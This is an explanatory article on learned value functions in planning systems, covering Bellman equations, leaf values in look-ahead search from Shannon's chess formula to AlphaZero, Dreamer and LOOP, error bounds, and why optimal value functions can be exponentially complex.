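# Learned value functions in planning systems: why they are hard to represent, interpret and explain

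## Planning, rewards and value functions

A value function assigns a single number to each situation a system can be in, representing the total reward the system can expect from that point on. The idea comes from the mathematics of optimal control and is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn what to do from a numerical reward. Planning systems for board games, robots and, more recently, language-model reasoning use value functions because a planner can simulate only so many steps ahead and must estimate the reward that would follow. In most current systems, a neural network produces this estimate without explaining it.

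### States, actions and returns

In the field's standard textbook (2018), Sutton and Barto describe the problem as a loop that runs in discrete time steps. At each step the system is in a *state*, such as the arrangement of pieces on a chessboard or the joint angles and velocities of a robot arm, and takes an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and enters a new state. A robot in a maze might receive −1 for every step before it escapes, and a chess program +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future, so that the state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. A problem of this form is called a Markov decision process.

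A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. A *model* predicts the next state and reward. The rules of chess are an exact model of chess, but a robot usually has to use an approximate model, often a network trained on recorded movements. A *planner* uses a model to simulate the results of alternative actions and then chooses an action. The number of steps it simulates ahead is its *look-ahead horizon*, H.

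What the system tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of future rewards, with later ones usually discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Tasks that always end, such as games, don't need discounting, so γ can be 1.

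Nearly everything else depends on the fact that the return from the current step equals the next reward plus the return from one step later, discounted by γ.

### Values and the Bellman equation

The *value* of a state s under a policy π, written V_π(s), is the expected return if the system starts in s and follows π. The *action value* Q_π(s, a) is the expected return if the system first takes action a in s and then follows π. V_π(s) is therefore the average of the action values in s, weighted by the probability that π takes each action.

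The value of a state depends on the policy the system follows. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a grid of 25 cells and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Any move out of cell A gives a reward of 10 and takes the system to the bottom edge of the grid. Any move out of cell B gives a reward of 5 and takes it nearer the middle. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1, and all other moves give 0. For a system that moves at random, A is worth 8.8, less than its immediate reward of 10, because the system will probably bump into the edge soon after landing. B is worth 5.3, slightly more than its immediate reward of 5. For a system that follows the best policy, A is worth 24.4 and B is worth 19.4, because the system can go back and collect more rewards.

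Applying the property of the return to expected returns gives the *Bellman equation* for a fixed policy:

V_π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV_π(s′) ]

The term π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. P(s′|s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. The value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible actions and next states. There is one such equation for every state, and V_π is the only function that satisfies them all.

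For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions takes the place of the average:

V*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) ]

A system that had V* and a model would need to look only one step ahead. It could add each action's immediate reward to the discounted value of the state it leads to, and take the action with the largest sum. If it had the optimal action values, Q*, it would not need the model.

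The second equation rests on what Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal for the state that decision led to. If a better continuation existed, swapping it in would improve the whole plan, so the original plan would not have been optimal. Bellman wanted to avoid the classical approach, which lists every possible sequence of decisions, computes the return of each and picks the sequence with the largest return. Even a moderate number of stages makes that list unmanageable. He observed that someone who has to act now does not need the complete sequence, only a rule that gives the right decision for the current state.

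A route-planning example by Wu (2023), in *Dynamic programming*, shows how knowing the cost of the rest of a route avoids repeated work. A traveller wants the lowest-cost route to city 5 in a network of five cities. From city 2, the direct link costs 7, while the detour through cities 3 and 4 costs 0.5 + 1 + 3 = 4.5. By the principle of optimality, the part of that detour from city 3 onwards must be the lowest-cost route from city 3, at a cost of 4. Anyone who already knows that cost can find the best route from city 2 without re-examining the options after city 3. Wu calls these remaining parts tail subproblems, and dynamic programming solves them from the end backwards. Toussaint (2016), in *Dynamic Programming*, contrasts this method with tree search, which runs forwards from the present state and has to estimate the value of what lies beyond the part it searches.

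### The junction

A small decision problem shows the full calculation. A system is at a junction, s₀, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Going right takes the system through four states, s₁ to s₄, with no reward for the first four steps. The fifth step, out of s₄, gives a reward of 10, and nothing follows it.

We can calculate the values backwards from s₄, which has a value of 10. Each earlier state gives no reward, so its value is 0.9 times the value of the next state.

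| State | Next reward | Value of the following state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₄ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| s₃ | 0 | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| s₂ | 0 | 9 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| s₁ | 0 | 8.1 | 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 |
| s₀, going right | 0 | 7.29 | 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.561 |

The last line is the action value of going right, which matches the result of discounting the 10 directly: 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561. The action value of going left is 1, so the best policy goes right and the optimal value of the junction is 6.561. Under a policy that chooses left or right with equal probability, the junction's value is the average of the two action values, about 3.78.

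The answer depends on γ. Going right is worth 10γ⁴, which is less than 1 when γ is below about 0.56, so a system that discounts future rewards that heavily would be correct, by its own standard, to go left. The answer also depends on how far ahead the planner looks. If it simulates four steps or fewer, it finds a reward of 1 on the left and none on the right, so it goes left unless it has a *leaf value*, an estimated value for the state where the simulation stops.

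### From hand-written formulas to networks

Working backwards is exact, but it requires visiting every state. The junction has only a handful of states, while backgammon has about 10²⁰. Sutton and Barto estimate that solving backgammon's Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the day. Chess would take even longer. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each side in a typical game, which gives about 10¹²⁰ possible games. A machine that examined one game every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

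Shannon's solution was to look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula. The formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available, all counted relative to the opponent. Shannon offered it only as an illustration and called the two fractional weights rough estimates. The formula was crude, but anyone could see how each feature contributed to a score. For example, if White has won a rook for a knight and has one more doubled pawn than Black, with all else equal, the formula gives 5 − 3 − 0.5 = 1.5.

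The next step was to let the program set the weights. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it. The program scored positions with 16 adjustable terms at a time, which it drew from a list of 38. It changed their weights to bring the score of the present position closer to the score found by looking ahead, an early form of temporal-difference learning. This already made the scoring formula somewhat harder to read. Over the first 28 games of one test, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel also admitted that some of the terms had nothing to do with ordinary checkers lore and had been found more or less by accident.

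TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, could learn without a hand-made list of terms. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how a neural network, starting from random weights, learned to estimate the result from the position by playing against itself. One version received only the number of checkers at each location. With 40 internal units and 200,000 games of practice, it matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games using hand-made features. When Tesauro added those features to the new network's input, it became far stronger, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Tesauro also examined the weights of the 40-unit network and found orderly spatial patterns that corresponded only roughly to features an engineer might have designed.

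AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2016, also used a neural network to evaluate positions, and its published description cites the backgammon work, according to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*. Over these six decades, the estimates became much better, but people lost the ability to break an estimate into its parts, which Shannon's formula had allowed without extra work.

### Reward and value

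Reward and value are easy to confuse because both are numbers attached to states that measure how good something is. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) lists this confusion first among the practical pitfalls. The designer specifies the reward, which defines the task. The value is a prediction of how much of that reward the system will receive, and in any large problem the system has to learn this prediction. At the junction, s₁, s₂ and s₃ have zero reward, but their values are 7.29, 8.1 and 9.

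Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, because values are predictions of reward. Yet agents choose actions based on values, which are much harder to obtain than rewards. Sutton and Barto also warn designers against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might find ways to capture pieces and still lose the game. An estimate that having more pieces is good belongs in the value function, where experience can correct it.

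The scoring formula in Samuel's checkers program was partly learned and partly fixed. The program could change the weights of most terms, but Samuel fixed the term for being ahead in pieces by hand and regarded it as, in effect, one of the instructions that defined the task. If the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them.

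Rewards and value estimates can also go wrong separately. Suppose a planner at the junction looks one step ahead with the correct rewards and a perfect model, but has a poor estimate of the value of s₁, which is really 7.29. If the estimate is below about 1.11, the planner goes left and forfeits most of the return. Now suppose the values are exact, but the designer has entered a reward of 1 instead of 10. Going right is then worth 0.656, so the planner again goes left, which is the correct choice under the reward it was given. An observer who saw only the action could not tell which fault was present.

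### Interpretation and explanation

Finding out which fault occurred, or why a sound decision was sound, can involve two kinds of work. *Interpreting* a network means finding which properties of the state it picks up and how it turns them into a number. *Explaining* a decision means telling a person why the system took this action and not another. Writers do not always keep such things apart. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, some of which supply explanations while others make a system's behaviour transparent by design. Saulières acknowledges using "explanation" loosely for both. The survey sorts the work by what needs explaining, which can be a whole policy, a particular sequence of events or a single action.

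The single action at the junction is easy to explain. The planner went right because 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.561 is more than 1. But if the 7.29 came from a neural network, a person may also want to know why it was 7.29 and not 0.5. The comparison does not explain that, but an interpretation of the network might. Researchers might find that the network measures the distance to the payoff and reduces the value by a tenth for every step, or that it responds to the colour of the corridor, which happened to go with large payoffs during training. Either mechanism could produce the same number and the same decision here, but only the first would still give the right value in a corridor of another colour. The mechanism alone does not explain the choice, however, because the choice also depended on what the planner found on the left.

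## How a planner uses a value estimate where its simulation stops

A planner with a look-ahead horizon of H steps usually scores each sequence of actions as

J = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H V̂(s_H)

and acts on the sequence with the highest score. Here r₁ to r_H are the simulated rewards, s_H is the last simulated state, and V̂(s_H) is its leaf value, with a hat to mark it as an estimate. The factor γ^H discounts the leaf value because the return it stands for begins H steps from now.

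With an exact model and exact leaf values, one step of look-ahead would be enough. In practice the leaf values are partly wrong, so the number of steps the planner looks ahead, H, matters.

### Three steps of look-ahead at the junction

Without a leaf value, a three-step planner at the junction goes left, because the left-hand path scores 1 and the right-hand path scores 0. If it uses the correct value of s₃, which is 9, the right-hand path scores 0.9³ × 9 = 0.729 × 9 = 6.561, and the planner goes right. All three simulated rewards on that path are 0, so the planner prefers it only because of the value at s₃.

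An observer can infer little about the estimate from the planner's choice. The planner goes right for any leaf value above 1/0.729, or about 1.37, so estimates of 1.5 and 900 would lead to the same action as the correct value of 9.

### How much of the score comes from the leaf

The leaf value can make up most of the score even when rewards arrive at every step. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes Dreamer, a system trained to control simulated bodies from camera images. Dreamer simulates 15 steps ahead with γ = 0.99. If each step gives a reward of 1, the full return is 100. The first 15 steps contribute (1 − 0.99¹⁵)/0.01, or about 14, and the leaf contributes the other 86. With constant rewards, the leaf's share after H steps is γ^H, which at γ = 0.99 does not fall below half until H reaches 69. In chess or Go, where the only reward comes at the end, the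 leaf supplies the entire score unless the simulation finishes the game.

The leaf's effect on the planner's choice depends on how much the leaf values differ between the alternatives, even when they make up a large share of each score. If every sequence ended in a state worth 100, the leaf would add the same 86 to every score, and the choice would depend on the 14 points of simulated reward.

*CarlHOI* (Lin and Kocsis, 2026) describes a planner for teams of simulated humanoids carrying furniture past obstacles. Every half second, the planner compares nine commands, each of which shifts the point the team is heading for. It simulates 1.5 seconds of movement for each command and calculates the reward, which is progress towards the goal minus penalties for failures and for touching walls. A detour around a wall first takes the team further from the goal, so the reward over 1.5 seconds can count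 against the detour. The planner therefore adds a leaf value, the average output of five small networks that estimate the return after the simulation stops.

Lin and Kocsis tested teams of four without that leaf value. Success on a course with several obstacles fell from 55.1% to 34.8%, and success through narrow gates fell from 68.0% to 59.2%. With no planner at all, the teams succeeded 27.7% and 55.4% of the time. Removing the leaf value therefore eliminated most of the planner's benefit on the course. But removing a different component, which predicts each command's effect relative to leaving the command unchanged, lowered success on the course by the same amount. The two components evidently depend on each other, so the experiment does not isolate the leaf value's contribution.

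### Searching over sequences of actions

CarlHOI can score all nine of its commands. But a robot that chooses a torque for every joint has infinitely many possible sequences, so its planner has to search among them. Methods that start from rough candidate sequences and improve them are called *trajectory optimisation*.

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) describes a planner called LOOP. It draws a batch of random action sequences around an initial guess, runs each one through the model for H steps and computes its score J. It then weights each sequence by e^(J/η), where the constant η sets how strongly the weights favor high scores, and takes the weighted average as its new guess. After a few rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the resulting sequence. The planner then observes the new state and plans again from there. Engineers call this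 cycle of planning, acting once and replanning *model predictive control*.

The leaf value affects the result through the weights. Because J is in an exponent, raising a leaf value by d multiplies the weight of its sequence by e^(γ^H d/η), so a modest overestimate can pull the average a long way towards that sequence.

LOOP followed an earlier planner, POLO. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2018) tested POLO on a simulated humanoid and a simulated five-fingered hand. POLO used the simulator itself as its model, so the simulated steps were exact. It looked 64 steps ahead, which was about half a second for the humanoid.

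In one task, the humanoid started on its back and had to stand up. Sitting up brings some reward at once, while standing requires a longer chain of movements. With a short horizon and no leaf value, the humanoid sat up quickly and stayed sitting. With a learned leaf value, it consistently stood. Lowrey and colleagues then removed all the rewards along the way, so that the planner scored a sequence of actions only by the value of the state it reached after 64 steps. The humanoid still raised itself from the floor. The same value function gave poor results with only one step of look-ahead. It was accurate enough to distinguish between states the humanoid could reach in half a second, but too rough to rank the results of single actions.

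The hand had to turn a cube to a target orientation that changed at random every 75 steps. POLO's simulation always assumed that the current target would stay fixed, but the value function had learned from many changes of target. According to Lowrey and colleagues, it gave high values to states from which the hand could easily reach whatever target came next. If so, the leaf value accounted for future target changes that the simulation left out, and a person who inspected only the simulated movements would have missed this.

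POLO also used its leaf value to encourage exploration of unfamiliar states. It combined the outputs of several networks with a formula that gives a higher result where they disagree. A high leaf value could therefore mean that a state was promising or that the networks had little training on states like it.

Dreamer uses the same kind of score during training. It starts from states in its recorded experience, imagines 15 steps under its current policy, and adds a learned estimate of the return after those steps. It then adjusts the policy network to increase the total. When Dreamer acts, the policy network chooses the action directly, without any search. The learned values have shaped that network, but Dreamer produces no list of simulated alternatives to the action it takes.

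The training target depends on the value network even more than the 86% above suggests. Dreamer averages estimates that switch from imagined rewards to the learned value after 1, 2, and so on up to 15 steps, with just under half of the weight on the 15-step estimate. If rewards are constant, about 90% of the average comes from learned values. Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer with a version that had no value network and with PlaNet, an earlier system that planned with the same kind of model but without leaf values. With a 20-step horizon, Dreamer did better than both on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other 4. The alternatives, which ignored rewards beyond the horizon, succeeded only on tasks where quick reactions were enough, such as walking.

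### AlphaZero's tree search

In board games, a planner can build a tree of possible moves and replies. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a single value, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

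AlphaZero uses these outputs in *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which adds one position at a time to a tree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each round of search, called a simulation, into selection, expansion, evaluation and backup. For each move a from a position s in the tree, the search stores the number of visits N(s, a), the average value Q(s, a) of the leaves found after that move, and the network's probability P(s, a).

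*Selection* starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N_total / (1 + N(s, a))

where N_total counts the visits to all moves from s. This is the version in MuZero, a later program whose search Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, based on AlphaZero's. Over a search of 800 simulations, c stays close to 1.25. The added term is large for moves that have a high probability and few visits, so the search tries them before their average value is well known.

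*Expansion* adds a position to the tree when selection reaches one that is not yet there. In the *evaluation* phase, the network computes the position's leaf value, v. If the game is over, AlphaZero uses the actual result instead. *Backup* then returns along the path and updates the average for each move:

Q ← (N × Q + v) / (N + 1)

and adds 1 to N. The value always counts from the point of view of the player who makes the move. For tasks with rewards along the way, MuZero replaces v with the discounted rewards on the path plus the discounted leaf value. Each simulation therefore computes the H-step score, with H equal to the depth it happened to reach.

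A single leaf value can redirect the search. Suppose move A has a probability of 0.6, three visits and an average value of 0.5, while move B has a probability of 0.4, one visit and an average value of 0.2. With c = 1.25, A scores 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875 and B scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the search follows A. If the new leaf it reaches has a value of only 0.1, A's average falls to (3 × 0.5 + 0.1)/4 = 0.4. On the next round, A scores about 0.74 and B about 0.76, so the search follows B.

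In matches, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. Leaf values influence how many visits each move gets, so after 800 simulations the decision depends on hundreds of leaf values, whereas the decision at the junction depended on a single value, 9.

Traditional chess programs combine leaf values with *minimax* instead of averaging them. Minimax assumes that each side always picks the move with the best value for itself, so the value of one leaf can reach the top of the tree unchanged. Silver and colleagues argue that minimax carries the largest errors to the top, while a neural network's errors tend to cancel in an average. If 100 leaf values had independent errors of typical size 0.3, their average would typically be off by 0.03. The argument is weaker when the network overrates a whole family of similar positions, because errors in the same direction do not cancel.

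AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a leading traditional program, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. But the match compared two complete programs, so it cannot show how much of AlphaZero's advantage came from averaging its value estimates.

### How much a wrong leaf value can cost

Suppose the model is exact, the search always finds the highest-scoring plan, and no value estimate is wrong by more than ε. The leaf of the best plan may be ε too low and the leaf of a worse plan ε too high. After discounting, the planner can therefore choose a plan that is up to 2γ^H ε worse than the best one. If it carries out all H actions before planning again, it can lose this amount once every H steps, and the discounted losses add up to at most

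2γ^H ε / (1 − γ^H)

Lowrey and colleagues state this bound for POLO, and Sikchi and colleagues' bound for LOOP reduces to it when the model and the search are perfect. But this bound is too small for POLO and LOOP, because they plan again after every action. They can lose 2γ^H ε at every step, which adds up to 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ). The table gives both limits for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

| Steps simulated (H) | Largest loss if the planner carries out all H actions | Largest loss if it replans after every action |
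|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 |
| 10 | 19 | 181 |
| 50 | 3 | 121 |

The larger losses can occur. In one example, the planner can either exit for free or pay a pointless toll of slightly less than 2γ^H ε in every state. There are no rewards, so the correct choice is always to exit. Paying the toll opens a free path to a state exactly H steps away that the value function overestimates by ε, while it underestimates all other states by ε. Exiting scores −γ^H ε and paying scores slightly more, so the planner pays. One step later, the overestimated state is only H − 1 steps away, so a simulation along the free path goes past it. Paying another toll opens a path to a new overestimated state exactly H steps away, so the planner pays again, and this repeats at every step. A planner that carried out its whole plan would pay only once every H steps.

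If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100, so the limits of 198, 181 and 121 rule nothing out. The limits shrink in proportion to ε, so with an error of at most 0.1, the last would be about 12. They also assume the worst possible arrangement of errors, which a real value function may never approach.

Measurements on a robot planner suggest that simulating a few steps ahead can help a great deal. Bejjani, Papallas and colleagues (2018), in *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter*, trained a network to estimate how many pushes a robot would need to move a box to a target without disturbing two others. When the simulated robot took the action with the highest estimated value, it succeeded in 48% of trials. With the same network, success rose to 78% when it planned three steps ahead and 88% when it planned six. The six-step planner also tried six action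 sequences instead of three, so depth alone may not explain the last gain. The average computing time for a successful trial rose from 0.7 seconds with no planning to 5.8 seconds with three steps and 17.7 seconds with six.

The network supplied the planner's leaf values and also made it more likely to simulate actions with high estimated values. Checking every sequence of six actions would have taken 6⁶ = 46,656 simulations per decision, so the planner had to be selective. But it might never simulate a good action that had a low estimate.

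### Model error and the length of the simulation

Each extra step of simulation reduces the influence of the leaf value's error, but unless the model is exact, it also adds a chance for the simulated state to drift from the real one. Sikchi and colleagues include both effects in their bound. They measure the learned model's error, ε_m, as the largest difference between the true and predicted probabilities of any set of next states. After t steps, the accumulated difference can reach t × ε_m. This distorts the simulated rewards and may lead the planner to evaluate the wrong final state.

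The next table shows the two parts for rewards of at most 1, values of at most 100, γ = 0.99, a value error of 1 and a model error of 0.001. Each figure is the largest change that source of error can make to a plan's score.

| Steps simulated (H) | From the value error | From the model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 3.91 | 4.52 |

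By 50 steps, the model contributes over six times as much error as the value function. Most of the model's error comes from applying the value function to a state that the real system would not reach. A longer simulation therefore helps only while the value function is less accurate than the model.

LOOP was tested on tasks where both the model and the value function were learned. On simulated walking and manipulation tasks, it needed much less experience than the method that trained its value function needed when acting without planning. A version of an earlier planner with the same horizon but no leaf value did poorly. In another test, a simulated radio-controlled car had to drive fast around a circle. The car learned to drift when the planner used leaf values but not when it planned without them, because the benefit of drifting lay beyond the planner's horizon.

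The results also depended on which policy's return the values predicted. Sikchi and colleagues got poor performance from a leaf value that predicted the return of the behaviour in the recorded data, instead of the return of a policy trained to do as well as possible. They also found that learning became unstable when the planner's actions differed too much from those of the policy whose values it was using. LOOP therefore starts its search from that policy's actions and limits how far the plan can move away from them.

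MuZero benefited more from extra search in Go than in Atari games. It searches with a learned model whose internal states need not match anything on the board or screen. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it with searches of about 0.1 seconds, yet it still matched AlphaZero, which had the exact rules, when both searched for up to 10 seconds. Across 57 Atari games, performance levelled off at around 100 simulations per decision and then fell slightly. The researchers presume that the model was less accurate for Atari, but they did not test this separately.

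Frequent replanning makes a planner less sensitive to errors in its model. Bounds that assume an exact model do not include this benefit. Bejjani and colleagues varied the shape, weight and friction of the boxes so that the robot's model no longer matched them. At the highest level of variation, the success rate of a conventional planner that computed the whole plan in advance fell from 98% to about 16%. The success rate of the six-step planner, which observed the boxes again after each push, fell only from 88% to 83%.

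### When the leaf measures the wrong distance

Some planners receive an image of the goal instead of a reward. Their model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and predicts how each action will change the embedding. These planners commonly score a plan by the distance between the last predicted embedding and the goal's embedding. This distance serves as the leaf value, with smaller numbers being better, and is the plan's entire score. But the model's ordinary training does not optimize this distance to reflect how many steps remain.

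Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, examined the consequences in TwoRoom, a simple environment where an agent moves around two rooms joined by a door. The model was a reproduction of LeWorldModel, a published system of this kind. Under the published objective, the planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Model error over long simulations seems unlikely to explain the drop, because the planner never simulated more than 25 steps, and even 75 steps ahead the model's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing would move.

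The fault lay in the planner's distance measure, which rose with the true distance over short ranges, stopped rising at about 80 units and began to fall beyond about 120. Moving away from a distant goal could therefore improve a plan's score. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished further from the goal than it had started. A simple linear model could recover the agent's position from the embedding almost perfectly, so the embedding contained the information, but the published objective did not use it well.

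Singh tried two replacements for the objective and left the model unchanged. One used the linear model to read off the two positions and measured the distance between them. The other was a small network trained on pairs of recorded images to predict how many steps apart they were. The table shows the percentage of goals reached, including results for the weights released by LeWorldModel's developers.

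| How the planner scores the last imagined state | Reproduction, goals 25 steps away | Reproduction, goals 100 steps away | Released weights, goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 94% | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between positions | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| Predicted number of steps | 98% | 98% | 34% |

In the reproduction, the step predictor did best even though it tracked straight-line distance less accurately than the position method. This is because a planner needs an estimate of how long the journey will take, and straight-line distance leaves out the detour through the door in the wall between the rooms. For pairs of states equally far apart in a straight line, the step predictor's estimates were 24% higher on average when the wall lay between them.

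*Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) builds this property into the model itself. It trains embeddings so that the distance between two of them approximates a value function with a penalty of 1 for every step before the goal. The best version used a distance that can differ depending on the direction of travel. It solved 71% and 96% of tasks in two versions of a room with a wall, and 63% in a maze. The best model trained only to make predictions solved 55%, 89% and 54%. With a symmetrical distance, the value-trained model solved 49% of the maze tasks, fewer than the prediction-only model.

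Destrade and colleagues expect such values to be least accurate for distant goals. Training includes few of the possible combinations of distant states, and discounting makes their values almost equal. With γ = 0.9, moving from six steps away to five changes the value by 0.59, while moving from 51 steps to 50 changes it by about 0.005. A small error in the network can hide the second difference. Singh's step predictor counts steps without discounting them, so the difference doesn't shrink with distance.

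The learned score showed a different weakness with the released weights. Singh had first trained the step predictor on real images, but a planner applies it to imagined states. In the reproduction, imagined states were so close to real ones that the predictor's error grew by only 3%, but with the released weights it grew by 74%. Adding imagined states to the training data reduced the growth to 11%, and the 34% success rate in the table includes that correction. The position method ignores the wall but still reached 70%, which Singh attributes to a linear formula going wrong more gradually on unfamiliar inputs. The gap of 35 successes to 17 is large, but each success rate comes from 50 attempts in one small environment, with a single training run behind each set of weights, so the ranking could change elsewhere.

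## Why values can be complicated in a simple world

The rules of TwoRoom describe a single small move, but the number of steps to a goal depends on the whole route. Other planning problems can be similar, because a model describes one step, while the optimal value function summarises everything that follows from applying the model repeatedly with the best choice at each step.

Repeating a simple rule can produce a complicated function. Suppose a rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. A graph of this rule has two straight pieces, one for numbers below a half and one for the rest. Applying the rule twice gives a graph with four pieces, and applying it ten times gives 1,024. A reward that depends on where the system will be in ten steps can therefore be a very jagged function of where it is now.

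### A world that shifts binary digits

Dong, Luo and Ma (2020) built a decision problem around this doubling rule in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The state s is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and there are two actions. In binary, the first digit of s after the point stands for a half, the next for a quarter, and so on. Doubling s and dropping the whole-number part shifts every digit one place to the left and discards the first.

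Action 0 does only this. Action 1 does the same, then adds 2^(−H) and again drops any whole-number part. The reward is 1 if the first digit of the current state is 1 and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty of 2(γ^(H−1) − γ^H) for action 1. Here H is the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which roughly measures how far ahead rewards still matter. It is a property of the task, unlike the planner's look-ahead horizon. For each action, the graph of the next state against the current state has at most three straight pieces.

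With γ = 0.75, H is 4, so action 1 adds 1/16 to the state, which changes the fourth binary digit. It also reduces the reward by about 0.21. The table shows the best choices starting from the state 0.01100101, which is about 0.39 in decimal.

| Step | State in binary | Fifth digit | Best action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01100101 | 0 | 1 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 0.1101101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.101101 | 0 | 1 | 0.79 |
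| 4 | 0.01111 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1111 | 0 | 1 | 0.79 |

From the fifth step on, the state stays at 0.1111 and the system collects a reward of 0.79 at each step. The discounted total, which is the value of the starting state, is 1.98.

At step 1, the shift alone would leave a 0 in fourth place. Action 1 turns it into a 1, which moves one place to the left at every step and produces a reward at step 5. The system takes a penalty of 0.21 now in return for a reward worth 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. A planner that simulated only four steps without a leaf value would count the penalty but not the reward, so it would never take action 1. At step 2, the digit moving into fourth place is already a 1, so action 1 would not add a reward.

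The best policy is to take action 1 whenever digit H + 1 is 0. This rule is easy to state, but the policy's graph has 2^(H+1) pieces. With H = 4, for example, the fifth digit switches between 0 and 1 every 1/32 of the way along the line, so the policy has 32 pieces. At γ = 0.99, the discount factor Dreamer used, H is 100 and the policy has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ pieces, although the model still has at most three pieces for each action.

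The value function is even more jagged, because every digit of s affects it. With γ = 0.75, states just below a half have values close to 3. At exactly a half, the value drops to 1.42, even though that state gives an immediate reward and the states just below it do not. Those lower states have a long run of 1s to come, which will bring rewards without any penalty, while the state at a half has only 0s after its first digit. Smaller jumps occur at quarters, eighths, sixteenths and so on without end, so the graph is a fractal, jagged at every scale.

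### How much a simpler policy loses

This complexity matters because no simple policy does almost as well as the best one in this problem. Dong and colleagues proved that any policy earning at least 92% of the best expected return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H.

A policy with few pieces uses the same action throughout most intervals of width 2^(−H). In each such interval, digit H + 1 is 0 in one half and 1 in the other, so the action is wrong in half of the interval. The proof counts losses in only half of the intervals, where a wrong action loses at least 0.366 once H is large. The policy also cannot avoid these intervals, because under it the system stays spread almost evenly over the whole line. These losses average about 0.09 per step, when the reward is at most 1 per step.

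The theorem applies to neural networks because many of them compute functions made of straight pieces. In a ReLU network, the most common kind in this research, each unit passes on a positive input and outputs 0 for a negative one. Such a network has at most d + 1 pieces if it takes a single number as input and has one hidden layer of d units. A network that estimates action values needs at least half as many pieces as the policy it produces, so it also has to grow exponentially. Adding layers can help because each one can multiply the number of pieces. Dong and colleagues tried a network with as many layers as the problem had steps, which imitated repeated use of the Bellman equation. It could represent the values, but they found it hard to train even on a toy problem.

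The number of pieces depends on how the state is encoded as input to the network. If the network received each binary digit of s as a separate input, the best policy would only need to read one digit and flip it. People can also state the policy in one sentence, so a function with 10³⁰ pieces can have a short explanation. The theorem shows only that a shallow network that receives s as a single number must be enormous to represent such a function.

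### Fewer pieces through planning

With planning, the value function can be simpler. Dong and colleagues proved that a planner simulating k steps can act perfectly in this world with a leaf function of only 2^(H−k+1) pieces. The planner's policy has 2^k times as many pieces as its leaf function.

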